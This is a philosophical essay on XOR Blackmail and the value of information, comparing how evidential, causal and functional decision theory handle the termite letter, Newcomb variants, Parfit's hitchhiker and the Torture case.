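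### Schwarz's two conditions

Schwarz reconstructs the theorem for agents who evaluate an act by supposing that they do it, and finds two conditions that the proof needs. Write *N* for choosing without looking and *L* for looking first. For a follower of EDT, the conditions must hold for every act *a*, observation *o* and payoff *v*:

$$P(o\mid N,a)=P(o\mid L)$$

$$P(v\mid N,a,o)=P(v\mid L,a,o)$$

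The first condition is that each observation is equally likely whether she looks or chooses *a* without looking. The second is that, if she does *a* and *o* is the case, her chance of any given payoff is the same whether or not she looked.

For the termite letter, let *a* be the act of keeping the money. A woman who doesn't read the letter is then a refuser, while one who follows EDT and reads it is a payer.

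| | Doesn't look | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a letter, if termites are 10% likely | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of a letter, if termites are 50% likely | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if no letter comes and she keeps her money | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The first condition fails when termites are 10% likely but holds when they are 50% likely. The second fails in both cases, because the last row of the table doesn't depend on how likely termites are. So XOR Blackmail always breaks the second condition, but Diffractor's diagnosis covers only the first. By contrast, Schwarz uses a peek into Newcomb's opaque box to show the first condition failing, since an empty box is unlikely given that the agent takes one box without peeking but likely given that she peeks.

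Philosophers disagree about whether Good's theorem holds for CDT. Skyrms argues that it does, as long as the observation only informs the agent about the state of the world and doesn't change what her acts would lead to in each state. Schwarz thinks this argument is too loose and offers cases in which a follower of CDT should also prefer not to look. The termite letter never changes what a follower of CDT does, so it doesn't bear on this dispute.

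Good's proof does not cover FDT, for another reason: it assumes that an agent conditions on what she observes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, a follower of FDT does not do this. She uses the same probabilities before and after she opens the envelope, and loses nothing by opening it.

### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a weaker principle, which they call Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. She doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, she could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is silver and another if it isn't.

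Making an act depend on a question, in their sense, means choosing from all the ways in which it could depend on the answer. These include doing any one of the original acts whatever the answer is, so the best of them can't be worse than the best original act. The proof of Conditionality needs little more than this, so it holds even for people who violate Savage's axiom.

For the woman in the termite story, the question is whether a letter has come. She has four options, if we allow her to send the predictor $1,000 without being asked. With a perfect predictor and a 10% chance of termites, they compare as follows:

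| Plan | If she has termites | If her house is sound | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in either case | No letter, pays | Letter, pays | $101,000 |
| Pay only if a letter comes | No letter, keeps her money | Letter, pays | $100,900 |
| Pay only if no letter comes | Letter, keeps her money | No letter, pays | $100,900 |
| Never pay | Letter, keeps her money | No letter, keeps her money | $100,000 |

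An agent who chooses from this list before the post arrives will never pay. Conditionality is therefore safe from XOR Blackmail as long as "never pay" is on the list, even though the chance of a letter varies from row to row.

Ahmed and Salow need two further principles to get from Conditionality back to Good's theorem. The first is that any observation gives the complete answer to some question. The unmarked clock is their counterexample, but the principle holds for the letter. The second, which they call Equivalence, is that a rational agent who chooses after learning the answer gets the same result as if she had chosen from the longer list. If a follower of EDT goes wrong, it is here. She reads the letter, takes the act that then looks best, and ends up with the plan in the second row instead of the last.

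A follower of EDT can satisfy Savage's axiom and still violate Equivalence, whereas the person in Ahmed and Salow's counterexample breaks the axiom. Ahmed and Salow mention in a note that deriving Equivalence from the axiom also requires an assumption about how preferences change over time. Roughly, if someone now prefers one act to another in the event that a letter comes, she must not have the opposite preference once it has come. Before the post arrives, a follower of EDT prefers the plan of keeping her money if a letter comes, by $900, but once she has the letter, she prefers to pay, by $999,000.

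## Who would choose not to read, and where else does information do harm?

A follower of EDT who learns of the predictor's scheme in time can avoid the loss by making sure she never sees the letter. Doing so doesn't change her chance of termites. She would therefore pay up to (1 − *p*)*c*, the average cost of reading the letter, to avoid seeing it. That is $900 if the chance of termites is 10%, and $99.6 million for the trading program.

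A commenter on the forum post that introduced the problem made this point about the program. If the program knew of the researcher's plan in advance, it would send the researcher's emails to spam and block the researcher's calls, so it isn't really happy to pay for good news. The commenter thought this was less pathological than paying up, but still an odd way to manage the news. A reply compared the program to a follower of CDT who is about to face Newcomb's problem and can buy a potion that will leave her too weak to lift more than one box. She would gladly pay for it if she could drink it before the predictor examined her.

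Followers of CDT can also want a handicap, though theirs works differently. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the potion raises the CDT follower's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, because it causes the predictor to put a million in the box. Once the boxes are filled, she has no use for it. The spam filter's only effect is to save the EDT follower the money she would have handed over, and she wants it even after the predictor has made the forecast. If the post is already in her letterbox, she will still pay up to $900 not to look, because looking would lead her to pay the blackmailer.

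### Binding herself to refuse

The woman could also read her post but commit beforehand to not paying the predictor. If the commitment holds, it too is worth $900 to her, but a penalty for paying would stop her only if it exceeded $999,000. Suppose she signs a contract under which she forfeits $10,000 to a friend if she ever pays the predictor. When the letter comes, she follows EDT and compares a loss of $11,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, so she pays both the predictor and the friend. The predictor foresees this, and the contract raises the average cost of being a payer from $900 to $9,900.

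She needs no such enforcement to stay ignorant. As long as she doesn't know whether a letter has come, EDT itself recommends leaving the spam folder closed every day.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and argues that standard EDT breaks a version of this rule while standard CDT keeps it. The woman with the contract is a clear example of foreseeable regret. When she signs, she is glad that the forfeit is large enough to hold her to the contract. She also knows that if a letter comes, she will wish she had never signed and would pay up to $999,000 to be released. She will have learned nothing surprising about termites or predictors by then, since she foresaw both that a letter might come and that it might not.

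### When the letter is welcome

The case for avoiding the letter depends on having no useful way to deal with termites. Suppose instead that an early treatment costs $100,000 and cuts the damage from $1,000,000 to $200,000. With a 10% chance of termites, the treatment isn't worth buying without knowing whether the house has them, because it would save only $80,000 on average. A woman who never looks at her post therefore doesn't buy the treatment and expects to lose $100,000.

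A refuser who reads her post buys the treatment if a letter comes:

$$0.1\times(100{,}000+200{,}000)=30{,}000$$

A payer buys it if no letter comes, since an empty letterbox means that she has termites:

$$0.1\times(100{,}000+200{,}000)+0.9\times 1{,}000=30{,}900$$

| | Expected loss | Value of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | $100,000 | – |
| Refuser who looks | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Payer who looks | $30,900 | $69,100 |
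| Payer who first hears of the scheme from the letter | $100,900 | −$900 |

With the treatment, a follower of EDT still pays when the letter comes, because she compares a loss of $1,000 with one of $300,000. She no longer wants to block the letter, but she would still like to bind herself to refuse to pay, which is still worth $900 to her.

As Yudkowsky remarked, a refuser with termites gets a free warning. A payer can get the same warning from not receiving a letter, but only if she knows that the predictor is at work and when a letter would have come. If she knows neither, as in the last row, she finds out about her termites too late to treat them and does $70,900 worse than the refuser.

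How useful does the information have to be? Let *s* be the amount that early notice saves in an infested house, after the cost of the treatment. If the treatment isn't worth buying blind, a payer gains *ps* on average from looking and loses (1 − *p*)*c*, so she welcomes the letter when

$$s>\frac{(1-p)\,c}{p}$$

In the termite story, early notice would have to save the homeowner more than $9,000, which is less than 1% of the damage. If she could save that much by calling an exterminator a month earlier, she would have no reason to avoid reading her post. For the trading program in Soares and Fallenstein's version, early notice of a scandal would have to save more than $24.9 billion. The whole scandal costs $150 million, so nothing the program could do with the news would make the message worth reading.

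### Seeing into Newcomb's box

Information does far more harm in the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. In this version, the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the first box.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. A follower of EDT who can see the million takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is better news than $1,000,000. If she sees an empty box, she takes both as well. The predictor therefore nearly always leaves the box empty, and her average is:

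$$0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=11{,}000$$

If she wears a blindfold and the predictor takes that into account, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where EDT recommends taking one box.

| | Blindfolded | Sees the boxes | Value of seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | −$979,000 |
| Follower of CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| Follower of FDT | $990,000 | $990,010 | $10 |

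Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT would pay for the blindfold. A follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever she sees, so she has no use for a blindfold. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. Her extra $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty and she sees this and takes the $1,000.

Looking into the transparent box does harm in the opposite way from reading the termite letter in XOR Blackmail. The letter creates a correlation between paying and having a sound house, and EDT does badly by acting on it. Looking into the box removes a correlation, because taking one box is correlated with the million being there only until the agent looks. After that, her choice is no evidence about what the box contains, and EDT does badly because it has no correlation left to act on.

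The two problems also differ in what the agent's policy affects. In the termite story, her policy determines only which houses get letters, so reading can cost her at most the payment. In the transparent Newcomb problem, her policy determines whether the million is there to take.

In Isaacs and Levinstein's Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. The predictor has already forecast whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take, and has filled the opaque box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. A follower of EDT knows that if she learns what is in the box, she will take both, so she pays the dollar.

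Isaacs and Levinstein think this may be an embarrassment for EDT, but a lesser one than paying merely to receive better news. The dollar protects her against a later choice that she already considers a mistake. Ideally she would keep the dollar and commit her later self to taking one box, but that isn't among her options. By this standard, the woman in the termite story can make both kinds of payment. The $900 she would spend to block the letter protects her against her later self, while the $1,000 she sends to the predictor buys only news.

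Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure, but the traveller's life is at stake. She is stranded in the desert, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy wants $1,000 on arrival in the city. Under both CDT and EDT, the traveller keeps the money once she is in the city, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves her to die.

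Here, she is harmed by knowing that she has arrived. Suppose she is too feverish to know whether she is in the city or still in the desert, and can press a button that sends the driver $1,000 from either place. If her death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, her expected loss under EDT is $11,000 if she presses the button and $990,000 if she doesn't, so she presses it. Without the fever, she would refuse to pay once in the city, and her expected loss would be $990,000. Knowing where she is therefore raises her expected loss by $979,000, the same amount that a follower of EDT loses by seeing into the box.

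Yudkowsky and Soares call Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem precisely equivalent, and find it suspicious that many people would pay the driver in the first but take both boxes in the second. They suggest that the wording is responsible, since the Newcomb story describes a pile of money in front of the reader, while the hitchhiker story describes death in the desert and the betrayal of a rescuer.

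### Two cases in which followers of CDT look away

None of these examples gives a follower of CDT a reason to avoid information, but *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* has two that do. In the first, called Rain, you will choose between a black box and a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor forecast that you would look, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. If it forecast that you wouldn't, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. You think the two forecasts are equally likely.

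Under CDT, if you don't look, the white box is worth $1 and the black box 50 cents, so you take the white one. If you do look, you become confident that the predictor expected you to, and you take the black box. But while you are deciding whether to look, you think there is only an even chance that the black box contains the dollar. Looking therefore seems to lower your expected payoff from $1 to 50 cents, so you choose not to look.

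The harm comes from learning that you have looked, which is evidence about the boxes. What you learn about the weather does not contribute. Schwarz says the case violates the condition that each observation be equally likely whether or not you look. That is right only if the observation includes the fact that you looked, since the chance of rain is the same either way.

A follower of EDT would also avoid the window, and would expect to lose more by looking. She reasons that people who look get $1 and people who don't get $2.

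The second case is Middle Knowledge. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Somebody else secretly saw where the dollar went and slips you a note naming the box. You are 90% confident that the note is true. If you leave it unread, you will take the box the psychologist predicted and get the dollar. If you read the note, you will follow it, and your expected payoff drops to 90 cents.

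This result is strange for CDT in particular. If you have no idea which box you are about to take, CDT values the black and white boxes at 50 cents each, yet you expect a dollar from the choice between them. Schwarz's reconstruction of Good's theorem assumes that choosing without the information is worth as much as the act you would then choose. That assumption is harmless in EDT but can fail in CDT, as it does here.

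The contents of the boxes depend on what you would do without evidence, and the note gives you evidence. As with the termite letter, good evidence leads to a worse result, but here the evidence is just less reliable than the inclination it replaces, not misleading.

### A player hurt by what others know about her

Yudkowsky and Soares say it is a common view in economics that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. Economists hold this about a single agent facing nature, and exceptions are easy to find when there is more than one player.

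Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, give an example that amounts to a guessing game. A hider chooses left or right, and a guesser tries to name the side. If the guess is correct, the guesser wins $4 and the hider loses $1. If it is wrong, the guesser gets nothing and the hider wins $2. The hider may also decline to play, and then neither gets anything. When the guesser can't see the hider's choice, both pick sides at random, so the guesser averages $2 and the hider 50 cents.

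If the guesser instead sees the hider's choice before guessing, and the hider knows this, the hider is certain to lose $1 by playing. She therefore declines, and the guesser's payoff falls from $2 to $0. The guesser would rather not see the choice, or would like to promise to guess at random anyway, but the hider has no reason to believe that promise.

The guesser is harmed only because the hider knows she can see. If she could peek in secret, the hider would go on playing and she would win $4 every time. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) uses this kind of point to object to examples of harmful information. Such examples compare the equilibria of two different games, and Neyman argues that one should embed both in a single larger game of incomplete information. If only one player's information improves, that player is then never worse off in equilibrium. This preserves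 the principle that information does no harm when the information is secret, but a guesser whose opponent knows she can see is still worse off.

Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that a slight change to almost any game can give a player more information and a lower payoff, unless one restricts in advance which changes to allow.

The hider reacts to the guesser's being informed because she takes for granted how an informed guesser will play, so she won't play even with one who privately intends to guess at random. The termite predictor makes no such assumption about people who read their letters, so a woman who reads her post and refuses to pay is just as safe from the predictor as one who never looks.

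### Can information ever hurt a follower of FDT?

Yudkowsky and Soares list as an advantage of FDT that its followers "assign non-negative value to information". They explain this as a side effect of always acting as one would have precommitted to act. They don't offer a proof, but it isn't hard to construct one and see which assumptions it requires.

Let *a*\* be the best act for an agent who doesn't look. If she looks, she can choose any policy *π*, and one of the available policies is to do *a*\* whatever she sees:

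$$\max_\pi V(\text{look},\pi)\;\ge\;V(\text{look, then }a^*\text{ regardless})\;=\;V(\text{don't look},a^*)$$

The inequality is the same step as in Good's proof. The equals sign assumes that someone who looks and ignores what she sees does as well as someone who performs the same act without looking. The termite letter and the transparent Newcomb problem both meet this requirement.

In the rain example, someone who looks out of the window and takes the white box anyway finds it empty, though it would have held $2 if she had never looked. FDT doesn't protect her, because the predictor's forecast depends on whether her decision procedure has her look. A follower of FDT gets $1 if she looks and $2 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $1 to avoid learning about the weather. Defenders of FDT can fairly reply that the predictor penalises her for going to the window, and that she would lose the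 same dollar if she stood there with her eyes shut. But then the claim that FDT protects her from harmful information covers only information that nobody rewards or penalises her for seeking.

In the guessing game, whether a guesser who follows FDT benefits from seeing depends on what the hider can predict. If the hider can predict her policy, she benefits. When she names the correct side with probability *x*, the hider averages 2 − 3*x*, which is positive as long as *x* is below two thirds. The hider therefore keeps playing below that threshold, and the guesser can average almost $2.67. Young and Belmonte find a matching threshold for a guesser who sees the hider's choice only some of the time, with the hider playing until the chance of seeing reaches one in three. If the hider knows only that the guesser can see, and assumes that she will exploit it, a guesser who follows FDT gets nothing,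 like any other guesser.

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their broader claim, that FDT outperforms its rivals, to what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem itself. This restriction excludes the suspicious hider, who responds to what the guesser knows, regardless of what the guesser does. It doesn't clearly exclude Rain, since looking out of a window is behaviour, so the claim about information needs a further restriction.

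The proof also assumes that the agent can ignore what she has learned. In Middle Knowledge, ignoring the note would mean taking the box she would have taken without it, and she may no longer know which box that was. A computer program could rerun its decision procedure without the note and collect the dollar. A person who couldn't do this would be 10 cents worse off for reading the note, even if she followed FDT.

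There is a further gap between the argument and the formula for FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares give in the same paper. An agent who always acts as she would have precommitted to act must choose a whole policy, but their formula sets one output at a time. The termite letter with the $100,000 treatment shows the difference. Suppose a follower of this formula is sure that she would buy the treatment if no letter came. When one does come, she compares:

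| Her output for "letter" | Expected loss, given that she treats when no letter comes |
|---|---|
| Pay, don't treat | $30,900 |
| Refuse, treat | $120,000 |
| Refuse, don't treat | $190,000 |

She expects to respond to an empty letterbox by spending $100,000 on a treatment. Refusing to pay looks terrible because she would then get no letter when her house is sound, and would buy a treatment she doesn't need. So she pays, and because she pays, an empty letterbox does mean termites and buying the treatment is the right response to it. Each response is best given the other. But she would lose only $30,000 on average if she changed both, refusing to pay and buying the treatment when a letter comes, and doing nothing when none does.

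The information is still worth having in that example, but different figures can make it harmful. If the treatment cost $2,000 and prevented $10,000 of damage, it would again not be worth buying without more information, and a woman who never read her post would expect to lose $100,000. One stuck with the same pair of outputs would expect to lose $100,100, so reading her post would cost her $100. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies, and that the choice of version makes no difference to the problems in their paper. The choice does matter in this problem, because the version that compares policies refuses to pay and gains $800 by reading the post.

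## Does the problem refute evidential decision theory?

Critics of EDT value XOR Blackmail because EDT is the only one of the three theories that recommends paying. In each of the three problems below, a different theory disagrees with the other two.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box | CDT |
| Transparent Newcomb, million in view | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | FDT |
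| XOR Blackmail, letter in hand | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | EDT |

Proponents of CDT and FDT disagree about both versions of Newcomb's problem, but they can agree that paying the predictor after reading the termite letter is a mistake. Rejecting EDT because of the letter therefore doesn't settle how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

### Managing the news

Lewis charged that EDT endorses managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". The woman in the termite story seems to fit the charge well, because she spends $1,000 and gets only a sign that her house is sound.

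Levinstein and Soares conclude in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that cases like this show EDT to be "fatally flawed". They argue that acting rationally means trying to bring about good outcomes, so what matters is how the world depends on what one does. But EDT's formula also counts spurious correlations.

Evidentialists, who defend EDT, will reject the first step. Isaacs and Levinstein criticize EDT but present the evidentialist's case fairly. To know how well you would do by performing an act, it seems natural to consider only the possible worlds in which you perform it. If a woman holds a perfect predictor's letter, all the worlds in which she pays are free of termites. If she pays, she should therefore expect to lose only $1,000, and this expectation will be correct.

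Levinstein and Soares set out to find problems that are uncontroversially fatal to EDT and CDT, yet they concede that some readers may be tempted to pay the predictor. They hope the temptation will fade once those readers have seen how FDT handles the case.

Whether the woman is an ostrich depends on what the word means. Ahmed, who defends EDT, distinguishes several senses. In some, every standard theory is ostrich-like, and in others not even EDT is. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed prefers to reserve the term for theories that recommend tampering directly with one's own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, since taking it is no evidence that anything is fantastic. The woman isn't an ostrich in this sense, because if she pays, she comes to believe that her house is sound, and it is. Isaacs and Levinstein agree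 about the pill and don't want to argue over the definition, but they object that EDT recommends acts whose only value is as news.

The critics also disagree about why paying is a mistake. Suppose the predictor had instead planted termites in the house of everyone who would refuse, and then written to everybody. As in the original story, the termites are either there or not by the time the letter arrives. A follower of CDT keeps her $1,000 and has termites, while followers of EDT and FDT pay and have none. So a follower of FDT must object to paying in the original story because the termites there don't depend on her decision procedure. She can't object simply because it is too late to do anything about them, since that is also true in the second story, where she pays.

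### Why ain'cha rich?

A favourite argument of evidentialists is that in Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT usually leave with a million dollars, while people who follow CDT usually leave with a thousand. Lewis reported in 1981 that those who take one box had begun asking "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" to taunt those who take both.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, treats the taunt as an inference to the best explanation. People who take EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than people who take CDT's. According to the argument, the best explanation is that EDT's advice is rational and CDT's isn't.

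In XOR Blackmail the same reasoning counts against EDT. With a 10% chance of termites, payers lose $100,900 on average and refusers lose $100,000. The $900 gap is much smaller than the gap in Newcomb's problem, but the argument only needs one group to do better. The gap can also grow without limit if the game is repeated. An EDT agent who moved house every year for a century would expect to get ten infested houses and 90 letters, and to pay $90,000 in all. Someone who always refused would expect the same number of infested houses but pay nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that any competent predictor who knows that an agent follows EDT can reliably extract money from the agent by sending carefully constructed good news.

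This is still not quite the case Lewis wanted. According to Wells, Lewis looked for a problem that would put a follower of EDT in the position of a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem. She would be certain, when she chose, that the act her theory calls irrational goes with a rich reward. Lewis decided that there couldn't be such a problem, because EDT would recommend any act that she was certain went with a rich reward. The termite letter doesn't prove Lewis wrong, because a woman holding it thinks that the payers in her position are the rich ones. She can see that payers are poorer only by looking at people who never got a letter.

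Followers of CDT usually reply to the taunt that people's wealth is evidence of how well they choose only if they had equal opportunities. Wells illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and grows rich. Green, who doesn't, takes both and stays fairly poor. Nobody would conclude that Blue chooses well, since Blue leaves $1,000 behind every month and is rich only because of the observer's preference. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar, because if the predictor works from a brain scan, people with the right kind of brain find a million in the box and the others don't.

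By this test, the argument against EDT in the termite story is sound if it compares all payers with all refusers, whether or not they get a letter, because both groups are equally likely to have termites. Comparing only people who get the letter fails the test, since all the payers among them have termite-free houses and all the refusers have infested ones.

But the test is not neutral, because Wells defines "opportunity" as the circumstances that a person cannot causally affect. A follower of FDT wants credit for the million in Newcomb's problem, and so has to reject the test, as the evidentialist does.

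Wells also offers a new case in which everyone has the same opportunity and EDT loses money. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, with no extra benefit from paying. A predictor forecasts your choice and then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor predicted you would take it for free, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor predicted you would buy it. In the other two cases, a second coin decides.

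With a perfect predictor, buying the box is better news than taking it for free by about $333, whether the light is on or off. A follower of EDT foresees that she would buy the box after seeing the light, so she pays a $2,000 fee to avoid looking. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

Wells rejects the defence that a follower of EDT loses only because she can't bind herself to take the box for free after looking, since a follower of CDT can't bind herself either and still does better. Likewise, a follower of CDT can safely open the termite letter without signing a contract first.

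Isaacs and Levinstein have a different objection to Wells's case, which is that the two agents don't really face the same decision problem because they have different beliefs about what they will do. This objection is weaker against XOR Blackmail. Unless the woman is certain what she will do, she should pay according to EDT and refuse according to CDT, whichever she expects to do. One can therefore compare two women who start with the same beliefs and follow different theories.

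### Whom should one count?

No philosopher who defends EDT appears to have published a reply to XOR Blackmail itself. The direct defences are comments on internet forums. The best of them is that a commitment to refuse would have been worth making beforehand, but now that the letter has come, the outcome in which the woman pays is by far the better of those still possible.

On this view, the average over all payers is irrelevant. The woman knows that she has a letter, so she should compare herself with other people who have letters. Among them, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, so an evidentialist can use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against refusing.

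There are at least three groups one might count, and each favours a different theory:

- Everyone who faces the problem from the start. By this count, refusers beat payers in the termite story, and people who take one box do best in both versions of Newcomb's problem. These are FDT's verdicts.
- Everyone with the same evidence as the agent. Now payers beat refusers. One box is still best in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but among people who can see the million, those who take both boxes are $1,000 richer. These are EDT's verdicts.
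- Everyone in the same circumstances, meaning the same state of the house or the same contents of the box. Refusers and people who take both boxes come out $1,000 ahead every time, as CDT says they should.

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld argues that this sort of thing is unavoidable. There is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem. Finding one would probably be as hard as finding the right theory, because it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a plausible theory.

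A supporter of FDT has answered that one could run the game with 1,000 people, 500 of whom have termites, and see which theory does best. Payers would lose $500 more on average than refusers, so EDT would do worse overall. Among the people who got letters, however, payers would be $999,000 better off than refusers. An evidentialist could work out both figures in advance and accept them. Neither side disputes that paying is a costly policy, so the experiment would not settle which comparison should guide someone who has received a letter.

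In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a similar complaint about the claim that FDT outperforms CDT. Someone who already faces an ordinary blackmailer, and can avoid ruin by paying a dollar, does much better by following CDT and paying. FDT does better only if one also counts the threats that blackmailers never make because their targets would refuse. Schwarz thinks an engineer building an agent might reasonably count them, but denies that this makes it rational to refuse after receiving a threat.

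The claim that payers are poorer doesn't refute EDT without a further argument that the comparison should include people who never got a letter. It does challenge evidentialists who rely on the taunt in Newcomb's problem. If they mean that one-boxers are richer overall, they must explain why that stops mattering when the letter comes. If they mean that an agent should compare herself only with people who share her evidence, they are consistent, but a follower of CDT has no more reason to accept that comparison than to accept EDT.

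### Is the problem fair?

For any decision theory, someone can design a problem that makes it look bad. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards exactly those people who follow the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. These people would get rich, but that would not be a reason to adopt the rule.

A comment on the forum post *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* defends EDT by arguing that doing badly against an attacker who targets your theory doesn't show that the theory is bad. It describes blackmail as essentially a violent attack and says an attacker could just as well single out people who follow CDT. It adds that people often give in to real blackmail, such as ransomware, and think they are better off for it.

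The termite predictor, though, considers only whether the woman would pay, not which decision theory she follows. A follower of CDT who would pay, perhaps because she had drawn the wrong causal diagram, would get the same letters as a follower of EDT. The predictor also can't hurt anyone who keeps her money. Ransomware is a poor comparison too, because a victim who pays may get her files back, while paying the $1,000 has no effect on the termites.

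The first requirement of Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard for a fair problem is that the agent's beliefs be accurate. The smoking lesion fails this requirement. They point out that if everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking and the lesion aren't correlated, and an agent who believes they are is mistaken. They advise philosophers to abandon that case. XOR Blackmail doesn't have this defect, because the predictor's rule is what makes paying associated with a sound house, and it would do so even if everybody in town paid.

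Yudkowsky and Soares also require the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour in the problem, which is harder to apply. XOR Blackmail fails this requirement if it is read literally, because the woman's losses depend mostly on termites. Schwarz reports that followers of CDT object to Newcomb's problem on the same ground, since what they get depends on the contents of a box they can't control. Schwarz also asks what kind of dependence is meant. If it is evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidentialists will say this is the right way to judge.

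Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. In a footnote, they describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a hidden copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. The penalty depends only on what people do, but Fiona always loses, so the game is intuitively unfair to her. They would compare her result with Carl's in a corresponding game that punishes acting like a copy of Carl, but they don't know how to construct such counterparts in a principled and general way.

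The termite story includes a forecast of what the woman herself will do, but no hidden copy of someone who follows a particular theory. Whether she has termites is a matter of luck, and payers and refusers run the same risk. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, people who take both boxes usually find the opaque box empty. It is hard to think of a standard that would make Newcomb's problem fair and XOR Blackmail unfair, so an evidentialist who blames followers of CDT for their own poverty in Newcomb's problem can't reasonably complain about XOR Blackmail.

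### The Torture case

Isaacs and Levinstein accept that any sensible theory comes out best by its own measure. They therefore think the strongest objection to a theory is a case that makes its measure look foolish. They believe XOR Blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but that their own case, Torture, supports it more strongly.

Kidnappers are holding a man named John. They privately toss a fair coin and will free him unharmed if it lands heads, but torture him if it lands tails. First they put him in a cell with a coloured light for two rounds. If the coin landed tails, the light flashes red with 90% probability and green with 10%. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed.

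When John sees green, he has nothing to decide. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it will flash red in any later round. If he pays in the second round, he just loses the dollar. The kidnappers erase his memory after he decides. John is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red. He now sees a red flash and doesn't know which round it is.

If John is someone who doesn't pay, nobody has rigged the light, and red means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, the two flashes must be red and red, or green and red. With two reds, the chance of torture is 90%, because the second flash was rigged and is not evidence. With a green and a red, the signals cancel out, so the chance is 50%. John doesn't know which sequence he is in, so his probability of torture if he pays is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore good news, and because John cares much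 more about torture than about a dollar, he pays under EDT.

It helps to imagine 2,000 prisoners who refuse and 2,000 who pay, with the coin landing tails for half of each group.

| | Red flashes seen by prisoners awaiting torture | Red flashes seen by prisoners awaiting release | Share seen by prisoners awaiting torture | Prisoners awaiting torture | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,800 | 200 | 90% | 1,000 | $0 |
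| Pay | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% | 1,000 | $2,180 |

The second group has spent $2,180 on 180 extra red flashes. Each flash is therefore slightly less alarming, but the kidnappers torture just as many people. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns its customers the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false alarms at random. The false alarms would make each warning less worrying without preventing any migraines. EDT wouldn't recommend paying the fee in advance, but a customer who had just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid it.

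They prefer Torture to XOR Blackmail for two main reasons. Torture needs no uncanny predictor, only a man who knows he would do the same thing twice, and it shows a follower of EDT tampering with a signal to get better news from it. They add that the tickle defence clearly fails in Torture, though they grant that a ratification requirement would plausibly change the verdict. Readers who think losing one's memory is itself a failure of rationality can replace the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

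The two cases also differ in whether payers do better when one counts people. In XOR Blackmail, an evidentialist can point out that, among people with letters, payers are better off. In Torture, 1,180 of the 2,000 prisoners in each group see red at least once, and 990 of those 1,180 are awaiting torture, whether they pay or not. Payers do better only when one counts flashes instead of prisoners.

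But this is also the argument's weak point. Suppose John thinks he can infer from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then 990 out of 1,180, or about 84%, whether he pays or refuses, so EDT recommends keeping his dollar. The view that he should reason this way is called the Relevance Limiting Thesis. It holds that evidence about one's own place or time in the world should not change one's beliefs about what the world is like.

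The thesis is part of a long dispute about self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is. The best-known puzzle in that dispute is Sleeping Beauty, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking.

Isaacs and Levinstein say most philosophers reject the thesis, and mention a strange consequence of it. If each green flash were replaced with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red, John would be certain to see both colours however the coin landed. Under the thesis, no single flash would then give him any evidence about the coin.

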